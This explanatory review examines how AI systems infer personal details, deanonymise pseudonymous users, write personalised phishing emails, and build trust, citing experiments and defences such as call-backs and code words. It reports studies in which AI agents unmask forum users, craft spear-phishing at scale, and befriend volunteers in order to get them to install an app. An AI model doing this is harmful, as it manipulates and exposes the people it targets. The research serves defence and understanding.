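People reveal things about themselves without stating them. Someone who complains about a daughter's university fees is probably over forty, and someone who mentions a particular tram line probably lives near it. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes like location, income and sex from such clues in people's online comments.

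*GraphProfiler* (2026) covers a longer list, including age, education, income, occupation, relationship status, birthplace and current home. One test gives a model a small set of someone's texts and asks it to infer a single attribute. For age, it may use clues such as school dates, children's ages or retirement. The instructions tell it not to guess from stereotypes, to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support a conclusion, and to give its reasons and confidence.

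*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) used machine learning to infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments, and reports that even relatively simple models may be able to do this. It argues that everyday wording correlates with personal traits, and that large language models may have learned these correlations in training without anyone intending it. This fits the finding that models can estimate personality from people's own words about as well as established methods.

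The two kinds of inference differ in how easily someone can check them. If a model infers a user's age from her remark about a daughter at university, it can point to the remark, and she can explain that she had her daughter at nineteen. If it relies on a faint statistical pattern in her wording, she has no specific remark to clarify. A chatbot that then mentions the inferred age as a known fact is doing what the palm reader did with a lucky guess.

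### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many people write under pseudonyms so that nobody can connect their posts with their name. A skilled investigator could often piece together an identity from scattered details, but this took hours and was seldom worthwhile for an ordinary person's account.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. So they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in almost all the others, so 90% of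 the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent was less successful with two smaller groups of Reddit users, correctly identifying 25% of one and 52% of the other. The researchers also tried it on interviews that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent correctly identified nine and misidentified two. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves and couldn't fully verify them.

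For larger tests, the researchers built a method that compares accounts with a fixed set of candidates, using facts about people's lives and interests along with writing habits, such as never capitalising sentences. When they set it cautiously enough that 99% of its matches were correct, it still linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique that didn't use language models. Matching Reddit users across different film forums was much harder, and the method found only 2.8% of them at the same level of caution.

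People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying very hard to hide, so the 67% is probably too high for pseudonymous accounts in general. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over to ordinary accounts. If so, the agent's names would be less reliable in practice than in the test. In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person for about 7% of accounts. If it did the same with ordinary accounts but correctly identified only 10% of them, about two in five of the names it gave would be wrong. An attacker could set the agent to be more cautious, but a person it wrongly named would have no way of knowing about the mistake.

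Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab's group that language models threaten privacy mainly by making this work cheap, not necessarily by doing it better than a human expert. When such details are cheap to look up, knowing them is weaker evidence of who a speaker is, as with the bank customer's last payment.

### What users can see and delete now

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates Anthropic's current memory system to August 25, 2026, about two months after OpenAI's. Both systems save details without being asked, but they show users what they have saved in different ways. The table is based on OpenAI's help page and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

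| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What users can see | A summary of memories, and sometimes a list of sources under a reply | A list of topics, each of which users can open and read |
| Is it complete? | No, the summary and the sources may both leave things out | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Sensitive topics, such as health | May appear in memory if the user mentions them | Not stored unless the user turns this on |
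| If the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory from that chat may remain | Memories from that chat remain until the user deletes them |
| Chats that create no memories | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of a sensitive detail that users may want Claude to store, because it helps with recipes. Users who turn on the setting for storing sensitive details see a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude doesn't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if users ask. This is Anthropic's own description of its product, and Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT stored health information despite OpenAI's policy.

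To remove a detail from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other source that contains it, such as a file. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. A user can also choose "Don't mention this again", but this only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the detail up and doesn't delete the original chat or email. Since the list of sources may be incomplete, the user can't be sure that the detail has stopped influencing answers.

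OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Yildirim reports that OpenAI can use a user's memories and past conversations to choose which advertisements they see, if they have allowed personalised advertising. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see the conversations or memories and that advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers.

Google's help pages explain how to view and manage Gemini's memory summary. Users can disconnect an app at any time, though Gemini can still use public information from services such as Search and YouTube. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, users have to delete all the chats that contain it. Gemini saves adults' chats by default, and Google keeps new conversations for up to 72 hours even after a user turns this setting off.

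## Does personal knowledge make fraud more successful?

Personal knowledge makes fraud more successful, but usually by less than the best-known figures suggest. It helps most when it lets a fraudster impersonate someone the victim already trusts. Researchers have measured the effect by sending people harmless imitations of fraudulent messages and counting how many fell for them.

### How a true detail supports a false story

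A fraudster who contacts a stranger has to give a reason, and inventing a story to supply it is called pretexting. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretext as a made-up scenario that gives the recipient a reason to treat a message as legitimate. In phishing, the fraudster uses a pretext to get people to click a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing does this with a message written for one person, using facts about them.

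Suppose the woman who rang about the £64 garage payment is a fraudster. She claims to work in the bank's fraud department, and says that someone is attacking the man's account and that his savings will be safer in a new one. He can't check any of this during the call, but he can check the garage payment because he remembers making it. Once that turns out to be right, he is inclined to treat the rest of her story as if he had checked it too. Similarly, people are more inclined to believe a hot reader's guesses after she has named one real fact.

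The detail also makes the call seem normal. Real fraud departments ring customers about recent payments, so the man may feel he is following a familiar routine.

Personal details can also give a fraudster away. Francia and colleagues asked people why they found phishing emails convincing or unconvincing. Of 329 comments about how well an email fitted the person's work, 109 gave reasons for doubting it, often that a detail was wrong or vague. One participant distrusted an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

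### An email from a friend

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University ran the classic experiment, described in *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007). They collected the names of students' friends from public social network pages, then sent students an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a website that asked for their university username and password, though the site's address was clearly not the university's. The researchers checked each password with the university's login system without storing it, so they counted only people who had given away a real one.

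Of the 487 students who got the email from a "friend", 349 gave their password (72%). Another 94 got the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address, and 15 gave theirs (16%). The gap was widest among science students, where 77 of the 96 emailed by a "friend" gave their password and none of the 17 emailed by the stranger did.

The friend's name seems to have stopped students from noticing other warning signs. After they entered their password, the site displayed a message that the server was busy and they should try again later. Some came back and entered it more than 80 times. Because of a programming error, 260 students got a garbled message addressed to someone else that appeared to have been originally sent by the students themselves. Even so, 139 of them (53%) gave their password.

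This is strong evidence about impersonation, because only the sender changed. But it doesn't show that people trust a stranger who knows about them, because students who saw a friend's name thought the friend had written. Knowing about the friendship helped the attacker choose whose name to use, and the students already trusted that friend.

Jagatic and colleagues also chose students aged 18 to 24 who had made a lot of information public, so the 72% doesn't apply to people in general. When the researchers revealed the experiment, many participants were convinced that someone had broken into their email accounts. They didn't realise that their lists of friends were public, or how easily someone can fake a sender's name. Nobody who commented on the project's blog admitted being fooled, which suggests that surveys will underestimate how often phishing works.

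### Personalised emails to 7,700 university staff

Jagatic's team could automate its attack because every email was the same apart from the names. An email about the recipient's own work used to need a person to research and write it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could research and write such emails for thousands of people at once.

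The experiment involved 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and was part of its regular security training. Software searched the web for each employee's email address. AI models then turned the results into a short profile and wrote an email to match it, such as an invitation to a conference. Everyone had received a general warning about phishing a week before the emails started.

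| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a human expert | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from their research institute, BIFOLD, gives the increase as threefold in one place and 2.4-fold in another. The AI-written personalised emails cost about three cents each.

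Some of this disagreement comes from small differences in counting. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other three figures are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4%, or 2.6 times the overall rate for generic emails. The paper's more precise figure of 2.74 also includes the 99 personalised emails written by the human expert, which raise the average.

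How the researchers assigned people to the emails matters much more. They could find public information about only 4,010 of the employees. The other 3,731 all got generic emails, and they made up most of the generic group. These employees may have differed in other ways too. For example, someone whose address appears nowhere online may rarely use it, and so be less likely to open the email and click on it.

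To account for this, the researchers divided the employees with public information into three groups of about equal size by the length of their profiles, and randomly chose 200 people in each group to receive generic emails instead. The comparison is fair because only chance decided which kind of email these employees got. The table counts only delivered emails and combines the results for the two generic emails.

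| Public information about the person | Clicked a personalised AI email | Clicked a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| A lot | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| **All three groups** | **330 of 3,177 (10.4%)** | **32 of 547 (5.9%)** |
| None | Not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among people with public information, then, personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8 times, not almost three times. Chance is very unlikely to explain this increase. The evidence is weaker if we compare personalised emails only with the generic email that AI wrote, which 18 of 264 people (6.8%) clicked. If personalised emails were no better than that one, a gap this large would still appear about one time in fifteen.

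Even the fair comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal facts. One generic email asked people to reset a password and closely resembled the university's earlier training emails. The other invited them to take a survey. The personalised emails offered things like conferences and collaborations, which may attract more clicks from university staff even without personal details. They could also combine displayed knowledge, such as a mention of the recipient's research, with silent tailoring, such as a choice of topic, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

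The human expert's emails show that success depends on more than having the facts. The expert, a senior security researcher, had the same public information as the AI and spent only seven minutes on each email, but 24 of 99 recipients clicked. With so few recipients, the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. Czybik and colleagues used small AI models that can run on an attacker's own computer, and today's best models would probably close much of this gap.

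Time and money may matter more to a fraudster than the click rate. Each click took the human expert about 29 minutes and cost about 30 cents with the AI, so a fraudster with thousands of addresses can accept the AI's lower click rate. But a click is only the start of a fraud, and Czybik and colleagues, unlike Jagatic's team, didn't measure how many people would have gone on to give a password.

### Why people with the most public information clicked least

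People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, even though more information should make a personalised email more convincing. A personalised email worked hardly any better on them than a generic one.

Czybik and colleagues think the AI models handled long profiles badly. The emails stayed close to the facts when a profile had only a few, but when it had many, the models paraphrased more and drifted away from the person's interests. About 70% of the emails to people with long profiles shared almost none of the profile's most frequent words, compared with 62% and 65% in the other groups.

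These differences are small for such a large drop in clicks. The researchers also found that 17% of the words in long profiles appeared in the emails, compared with 18% for the other profiles. Since 17% of a long profile is more words than 18% of a short one, the emails based on long profiles may have contained just as much personal detail as the others.

However, the details may have been less accurate, because the AI models had more material to merge for these people and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. In a small experiment in Maroni's master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, *Artificial Scams*, none of the five students who received an email with the wrong name clicked, compared with eight of the 23 whose emails had the right name. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result fits what Francia's participants said about mistakes.

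People with long profiles may also have differed from the others. A well-known professor gets many invitations to conferences, including worthless ones, and may have learned to ignore them. People can ignore such invitations without being more cautious about phishing in general, and the table shows little sign that people with long profiles were, since they clicked generic emails about as often as the others did. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending some well-known people emails based on only a few of the available facts. If those emails got more clicks than emails based on full profiles, the problem would be how the AI handled long profiles.

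### Personal facts or just a better email?

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and emails at universities, and randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email.

| Group | What each person received | Clicked |
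|---|---|---|
| Control | A real spam email, slightly adapted, about a research workshop with a fee | 12% |
| Human expert | The same offer of a research collaboration for the whole group, with the recipient's name added | 54% |
| AI | An individual email based on the person's own projects and interests | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers where needed | 56% |

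The AI produced an accurate and sufficient profile for 88% of the people, and each email cost about four cents. The click rate was 12% for the control email and 54% for the AI's, but personal knowledge may not explain the difference, because the control email also differed in its writing, supposed sender and offer. It offered a workshop that cost money, which is less attractive than a chance to work with a researcher from a leading university. A well-written email with an attractive offer and no personal facts might have done nearly as well as the AI's.

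The human expert's email didn't mention anyone's own projects, yet it got as many clicks as emails that did. This suggests that an email might work just as well if it suits the whole group, in this case students and researchers. But this result isn't secure either. Only 24 people received the email, and 11 of them were mistakenly sent a version in which the link covered a large block of text. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the correct version. The AI's emails may therefore have been better than the one the expert meant to send, or the difference may be chance.

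Among participants who explained their reaction, about 40% in the two AI groups said the personalisation made them trust the email more, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group and nobody in the control group. People don't always know why they clicked, though. The participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they had more reason to click than the staff at TU Braunschweig, who had been expecting an attack.

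A fairer test would keep the writer the same and change only the facts. Francia and colleagues came close. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each person eight phishing emails. It had the least information for the first two emails and more for each later pair. The participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

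| Information available for the email | How convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The effect is modest, since even the least personal emails convinced many people and all the extra facts together added eight points out of 100. The colleague and the shared project made the clearest difference. Of the 358 emails that could use them, 300 came from a named person who mentioned the colleague, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. The rate for the other 58 works out to about 21%, which is lower than for emails that mentioned only the workplace. GPT-4o chose which emails would mention the colleague, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference fits the Indiana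 result, and the most useful fact for a fraudster may be the name of someone the victim trusts.

Francia's participants only said what they would do, and they knew what they were looking at. In an ordinary inbox, people might be less careful, or might never read the email closely enough to notice the details. Maroni's experiment measured real clicks, and the topic seemed to matter a great deal. Seven of 14 students clicked when the email matched their interests, but only one of 14 when it didn't. However, Maroni compared these students afterwards, and a student whose interests were easy to find may also have been easier to tempt.

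### A week of attention

All these emails used facts the sender already had before making contact. In a romance scam, the fraudster usually starts with very few facts and gets the rest from the victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of romance scam in which fraudsters spend weeks building a romance or friendship by text, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment.

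The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking whose captors had forced them to work there. One survivor said workers had to find out a target's job, family background, hobbies and daily schedule in the first few conversations. Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of the staff in such operations do the early work of finding victims and winning their trust. The 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards all reported using ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper.

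The researchers tested whether AI could build trust itself by having 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI agent. Both followed a similar plan, based on real scammers' methods, that relied on emotional support and regular contact. At the end of the week, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

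The volunteers trusted the AI partner more, and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. They also rated it higher for reliability, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 22 volunteers, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. They also sent the AI most of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say".

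There are several reasons to be careful with the 46% and 18%:

- They stand for ten people and four. Every volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many said yes to both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce so large a gap about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would be about 18%.
- The apps were different. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own excuse, and some people may simply have had more use for a productivity app.
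- The human partners weren't scammers. They were people from the university who had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their job. Professional fraudsters have months of practice, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than they are.
- Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. The researchers say that this had nothing to do with the study itself, but those who stayed may have enjoyed the chats more.

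The request to install a free app was also much smaller than a real scammer's request to transfer savings would be. The researchers say that their figures don't predict financial losses.

The experiment tests attentive familiarity that builds up over time. Neither partner had researched the volunteers beforehand. The AI had details of a volunteer's day because the volunteer had described it, and could refer to them later because the software saved a summary of each day's chat. This is closer to the nurse who remembers a patient's fear than to the caller with the bank details, except that the AI was meant to get the volunteer to do something.

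We can't tell from the experiment how much the remembering mattered, because the AI was also cheerful, available and quick to restart a quiet conversation. Some evidence even points against memory as the main cause. The AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and the volunteers readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." People usually take being forgotten as a sign that they don't matter, but a week of attention may have outweighed a few lapses. Comparing this AI with one that showed the same interest but never mentioned earlier conversations would separate the effect of memory from the effect of attention.

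This kind of fraud is hard to spot while it is happening because the early conversations are purely friendly, and ordinary content filters failed to flag them.

### Why personal facts no longer prove identity

Private facts were already poor proof of identity twenty years ago, when Jagatic and colleagues noted that fraudsters could work out mothers' maiden names from public records. They also described a Johns Hopkins University class project that showed how to build a database for identity theft from public information about Baltimore residents.

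AI has removed most of the remaining work, since it can now produce an accurate profile and an email for a few cents. Once most impostors also know a fact, stating it correctly is weak evidence of identity, as the earlier calculation with the bank caller showed.

Even without AI, personal facts have another weakness. People have to reveal a fact to prove their identity with it, and whoever hears it can use it later. If a customer tells her date of birth to a fraudster posing as her bank, he can use it to impersonate her to the real bank. She can't change it afterwards, as she could a stolen password.

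Better proof of identity depends on something an impostor can't get by learning about the person, such as control of a particular phone line or possession of a particular device.

### Call-backs and code words

The simplest way to use this is to end the conversation and make contact again through a channel the person already trusts. The man with the garage payment can hang up and ring the number on the back of his card. Ringing a number the caller gives him, or replying to a suspicious email, is no use because the fraudster may control both. If a friend's account may have been hacked, he should ring the friend instead of writing to that account.

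Hanging up also gives him time to think. According to research reviewed in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people often go along with scam calls even while they express suspicion, and a live conversation gives them little chance to reflect. Advice to "be suspicious" may fail on the phone, but a fixed rule such as "I always ring back" could still work, because the man doesn't have to decide whether he believes the caller and a real bank employee has no reason to object.

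Some people check in this way unprompted. In the Indiana experiment, some students contacted the friend whose name was on the email, who then learned that someone had forged it. Francia's participants often noticed when a message came through the wrong channel. One said they would look for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link in an email.

Families and close colleagues can also agree on a code word to protect against someone imitating a relative's or colleague's voice or writing. The word should not be a personal fact, such as a pet's name, because a fraudster could find it along with other personal details. The person who receives the call should ask for the word and never say it first. Families and colleagues should agree on the word face to face and keep it out of emails and chats, where a thief or an AI assistant with access to them might find it. A frightened relative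 may forget the word, so the family still needs call-backs. Code words also don't help with a stranger from a bank, because the stranger and the customer have never agreed on one.

None of the experiments described here tested how much money call-backs or code words save. The case for them is that, to get past them, a fraudster would have to take over a phone line or steal a secret that isn't written down anywhere, and both are much harder than finding out where someone works. Their main weakness is that people may not use them when a caller says every minute counts.

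### Training, filters and public information

Czybik and colleagues note that some studies find awareness training works, while others find little effect. Their results suggest that it may teach people to recognise particular kinds of email. In 2024, between 5% and 7% of the university's staff clicked on password-reset emails in two training exercises. Only 4.1% clicked on a similar email in the new experiment, but 10.4% clicked on the AI's personalised emails, despite the same training and a recent warning. This evidence is weak because the groups were different and some of the accounts may have been inactive.

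Training that tells people to look for bad spelling or an impersonal greeting could do harm by making a polished, personal email seem safe. It would be better to teach people that a correct detail about them needs checking, like any other part of the message. Organisations also need people to report suspicious emails, and personal details may discourage this. When Francia's participants chose not to open a link in an email, they would have reported 37% of the least personal emails but only 28% of the most personal. They were more likely to just delete the personal ones, which wouldn't warn anyone else.

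Filters can remove some phishing before anyone reads it. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails from the experiment, but language models may do much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 353 of the 363 phishing and spam emails that Heiding and colleagues showed it, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. However, 18 emails are too few to establish how often it raises false alarms. A model that wrongly flagged one in seven legitimate emails, far too many for any office, could still have passed all 18 by chance. The model also often based its suspicion on the sender's address, which wouldn't help if a fraudster had taken over a real colleague's account.

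Since some people will always click, Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the damage. If an account needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device, a stolen password isn't enough to get in. If each employee can open only the files they need, a fraudster who gets into an account can reach fewer files.

The researchers also advise organisations to publish less personal information that can be linked to an email address, but their own results show that this would be unlikely to help much. People with little public information clicked on personalised emails twice as often as people with a lot, so trimming a long profile might achieve nothing. Only having no public information at all prevented a personalised email, and a university can't hide the names and jobs of its staff. Removing particular facts may be more useful than reducing the total. Heiding and colleagues suggest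 starting with information that helps an attacker but doesn't help the person it describes. For example, a researcher needs a public list of publications but probably doesn't need a public list of friends.

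## Does an assistant that shows it knows the user win more trust?

An assistant that shows it knows the user seems to win little or no extra trust. In two large experiments, people clearly noticed that an AI knew things about them, but this made little difference to how they felt about it, and a warm manner mattered more.

This may differ from the evidence on fraud because a fraudster mentions a private fact mainly to support a false identity. People who open an assistant already know what they are talking to, so a personal detail can only suggest that the assistant cares about them or understands their situation.

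### Why one might expect it to

Between people, closeness usually grows when one person shares something personal and the other responds with understanding and care. Psychologists call the resulting feeling perceived partner responsiveness (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*). A patient who is frightened of needles gets this feeling when the nurse suggests she lie down.

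According to social penetration theory, relationships deepen as people tell each other more about themselves and share more intimate things. Psychologists have turned this idea into an exercise called the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. An assistant with memory might benefit from the same process, since its user can carry on from yesterday's conversation instead of starting again.

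Remembering someone's name can be enough to make them more cooperative. *What's in a Name?* (Howard, Gengler and Jain, 1995) reports three experiments in which people were more likely to agree to buy something from a person who had remembered their name. They took being remembered as a compliment, which helped to explain why they agreed. Forgetting a name didn't make people less likely to agree. Ray and colleagues' diaries showed that people mind being forgotten, but they may mind without refusing a request. *The Name Remembrance Effect* (Howard et al., 1997), a study of students whose professor remembered their names, argues that they did what the professor asked in return for the compliment.

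It is less clear that an assistant can pay this compliment, since remembering is probably weaker evidence of care when software does it.

### Five days of relationship advice

The most direct test is *Tailored to you*, an experiment by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They analysed results from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes daily for five consecutive days. On the last day, participants planned a difficult conversation with someone in their life.

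Everyone had first filled in a long survey about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- **Control:** the chatbot had no personal information and started afresh each day.
- **Memory:** the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** the chatbot received a summary of the person's survey answers from the first day onwards.

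The table shows how the memory and survey groups differed from the control group. Bold marks differences that were statistically significant.

| Measure | Memory group | Survey group |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the chatbot knew them and personalised its replies (7-point scale) | **+0.80** | **+0.94** |
| Closeness to the chatbot, average over five days (7-point scale) | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.12 | +0.17 |
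| Plausible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | **+0.48** | +0.28 |
| Would act on the chatbot's advice, first day (7-point scale) | **−0.34** | **−0.39** |

People noticed the personalisation. The differences in the first row were about two-thirds and four-fifths as large as the typical spread in people's answers (effect sizes of d = 0.67 and 0.79).

Closeness hardly differed between the groups. It rose over the five days, by about 0.6 points in the control group, which is ten times the largest average difference between groups. Coming back each day therefore seems to have raised closeness far more than personalisation did. The experiment was large enough to make it unlikely that either kind of personalisation raised average closeness by more than about a third of a point.

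The suggestions came from a task on the last day. People listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and the researchers promised ten cents for each one that would work. Participants could open a window of suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers considered half of these suggestions impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Everyone saw the same 20 suggestions, so the task tested whether the earlier conversations had made people more willing to accept whatever an AI offered.

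Personalisation didn't lead people to accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The measure is imperfect, though, because one of the "impossible" uses for a paperclip was as a compass needle, and a magnetised steel paperclip works quite well as one. Someone who accepted that suggestion may have known some physics instead of relying too much on the AI.

Akbulut and colleagues specified in advance that they would test closeness and acceptance of impossible suggestions. The findings on plausible suggestions and on willingness to act on advice were exploratory and weren't corrected for multiple comparisons, so they are more likely to be flukes. The memory group accepted slightly more of both plausible and impossible suggestions, and the researchers don't report testing whether the two increases differed, so the results don't show that memory made people more open to good ideas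 but not to bad ones.

In another exploratory analysis, an AI model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that people shared in their messages. The count rose faster over the five days in the memory group than in the control group. The memory group's average was also higher, at 3.34 compared with 3.04, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The groups gave similar ratings for how deep or intimate their conversations were. People may therefore, without realising it, tell more to a chatbot that remembers them, which would affect their privacy even if they didn't trust it more.

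The experiment tested displayed knowledge imperfectly, because the researchers instructed the personalised chatbots to be subtle and not to say outright what they knew. If a user liked quiet places, for example, the chatbot was supposed to recommend the library as a good, quiet spot, without adding "because you like quiet places". This is closer to silent tailoring, although people evidently noticed it. A chatbot that said "You told me on Monday that your sister never rings" might have had a stronger effect, whether positive or negative.

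### Did the knowledge feel intrusive?

On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. This willingness was the closest measure of trust, because people reported whether they would depend on the advice, not whether they had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have felt intrusive or presumptuous because it seemed to know people before any rapport had developed. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose.

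But the memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day, and willingness to act on advice was still 0.34 points lower in that group. The drop was almost the same, 0.39 points, in the survey group, whose chatbot had a detailed summary of each person. Since the drop also occurred when the chatbot didn't know people in advance, such knowledge can't explain it.

The instructions are a better candidate explanation, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Both personalised chatbots were told to avoid generic replies, work in personal details and match the user's tone and emotional intensity. The published instructions for the control chatbot include none of this. A chatbot told to sound personal without any personal information might give vaguer advice, or fill its short replies with sympathy instead. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could by giving the control chatbot the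 same instructions while still withholding personal information.

Other answers also count against the idea that people felt intruded upon. The personalised groups rated the chatbot's behaviour as no less appropriate than the control group did on the first day, and found it no creepier at the end of the study. A figure caption suggests that the survey may have increased people's regret about sharing information and that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy, but the results in the text don't establish either effect, because chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

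Over the five days, the gap in willingness to act on advice shrank by roughly half in the survey group and by about a quarter in the memory group, where the change could be due to chance. The researchers think people may get used to being known, but participants could equally have got used to the chatbot's style. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that personalisation made people more willing to follow advice than they would have been without it.

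Personal knowledge puts people off in some situations. White and colleagues reported in *Getting Too Personal* (2008) that people sometimes reacted against highly personal marketing emails when the company didn't explain why the offer suited them, mainly if they saw little use in the service. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which researchers trained language models on participants' own social media posts. Many participants called the results creepy, invasive or uncanny.

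The participants at Google DeepMind had much less reason to feel this way, because they had given the researchers the information themselves and it was relevant to a conversation about their relationships. A user might react differently to hearing the same facts from an assistant that had found them in an old email.

### Four weeks with and without memory

A longer experiment separated memory from warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the same model through steering, a technique that adds a learned pattern to a model's internal activity or subtracts it. The warmest version expressed feelings, joked and talked as if it had a life of its own, while the coldest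 was formal and distant.

The researchers also randomly decided whether each person's AI could remember earlier conversations. If it could, they instructed it to use what it remembered. The table compares the effects of warmth and memory on ratings from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Memory compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | No significant effect |
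| How likeable it was | +5.4 | No significant effect |
| How helpful it was | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 | +4.5 |

People clearly noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, those whose AI had a memory gave an average rating of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI had none. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, but warmth had nearly five times as much effect. Warm versions also made people feel more understood, by about 10 points.

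Some people credited the AI with a memory it didn't have. People whose AI remembered nothing rated the warm versions 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. Like Ruth's palm reader, an AI can seem to know someone when it is only being responsive. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory had so little effect. It is probably only part of the explanation, since real memory raised the personalisation rating by about 50 points, far more than the illusion did. Perhaps people noticed that the AI remembered them but didn't care very much.

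People preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest one. Warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with warm versions. Feeling attached to an AI is therefore different from enjoying it, and neither is the same as trusting its advice.

People had little practical use for the assistant's memory in either this experiment or the one at Google DeepMind. In ordinary life, an assistant that remembers a gluten allergy and reliably suggests safe recipes gives its user good reason to trust it more. Short conversations on topics researchers chose would largely miss this benefit, so the results mainly show that being remembered has little emotional effect in itself.

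### Closeness without any personal knowledge

People can feel close to a partner who knows nothing about them. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 university students did a version of the Fast Friends exercise by text. They answered a question, then read their partner's answer to it. They thought the exchange was live, but either human volunteers or PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written all the partners' answers in advance, so nothing the students wrote could affect what they read.

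Even so, the students came to feel closer to their partner, by about one point on a nine-point scale. When the questions were personal and the students thought their partner was human, they felt closer to partners whose answers came from the AI (4.48) than to those whose answers came from people (3.85). With small-talk questions, there was no significant difference.

The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and social life, and students tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words. The AI made up its personal details, because the researchers had asked it to invent six students and answer as them. The study compared only six sets of AI answers with six sets of human ones, so a few especially likeable characters could have noticeably affected the result.

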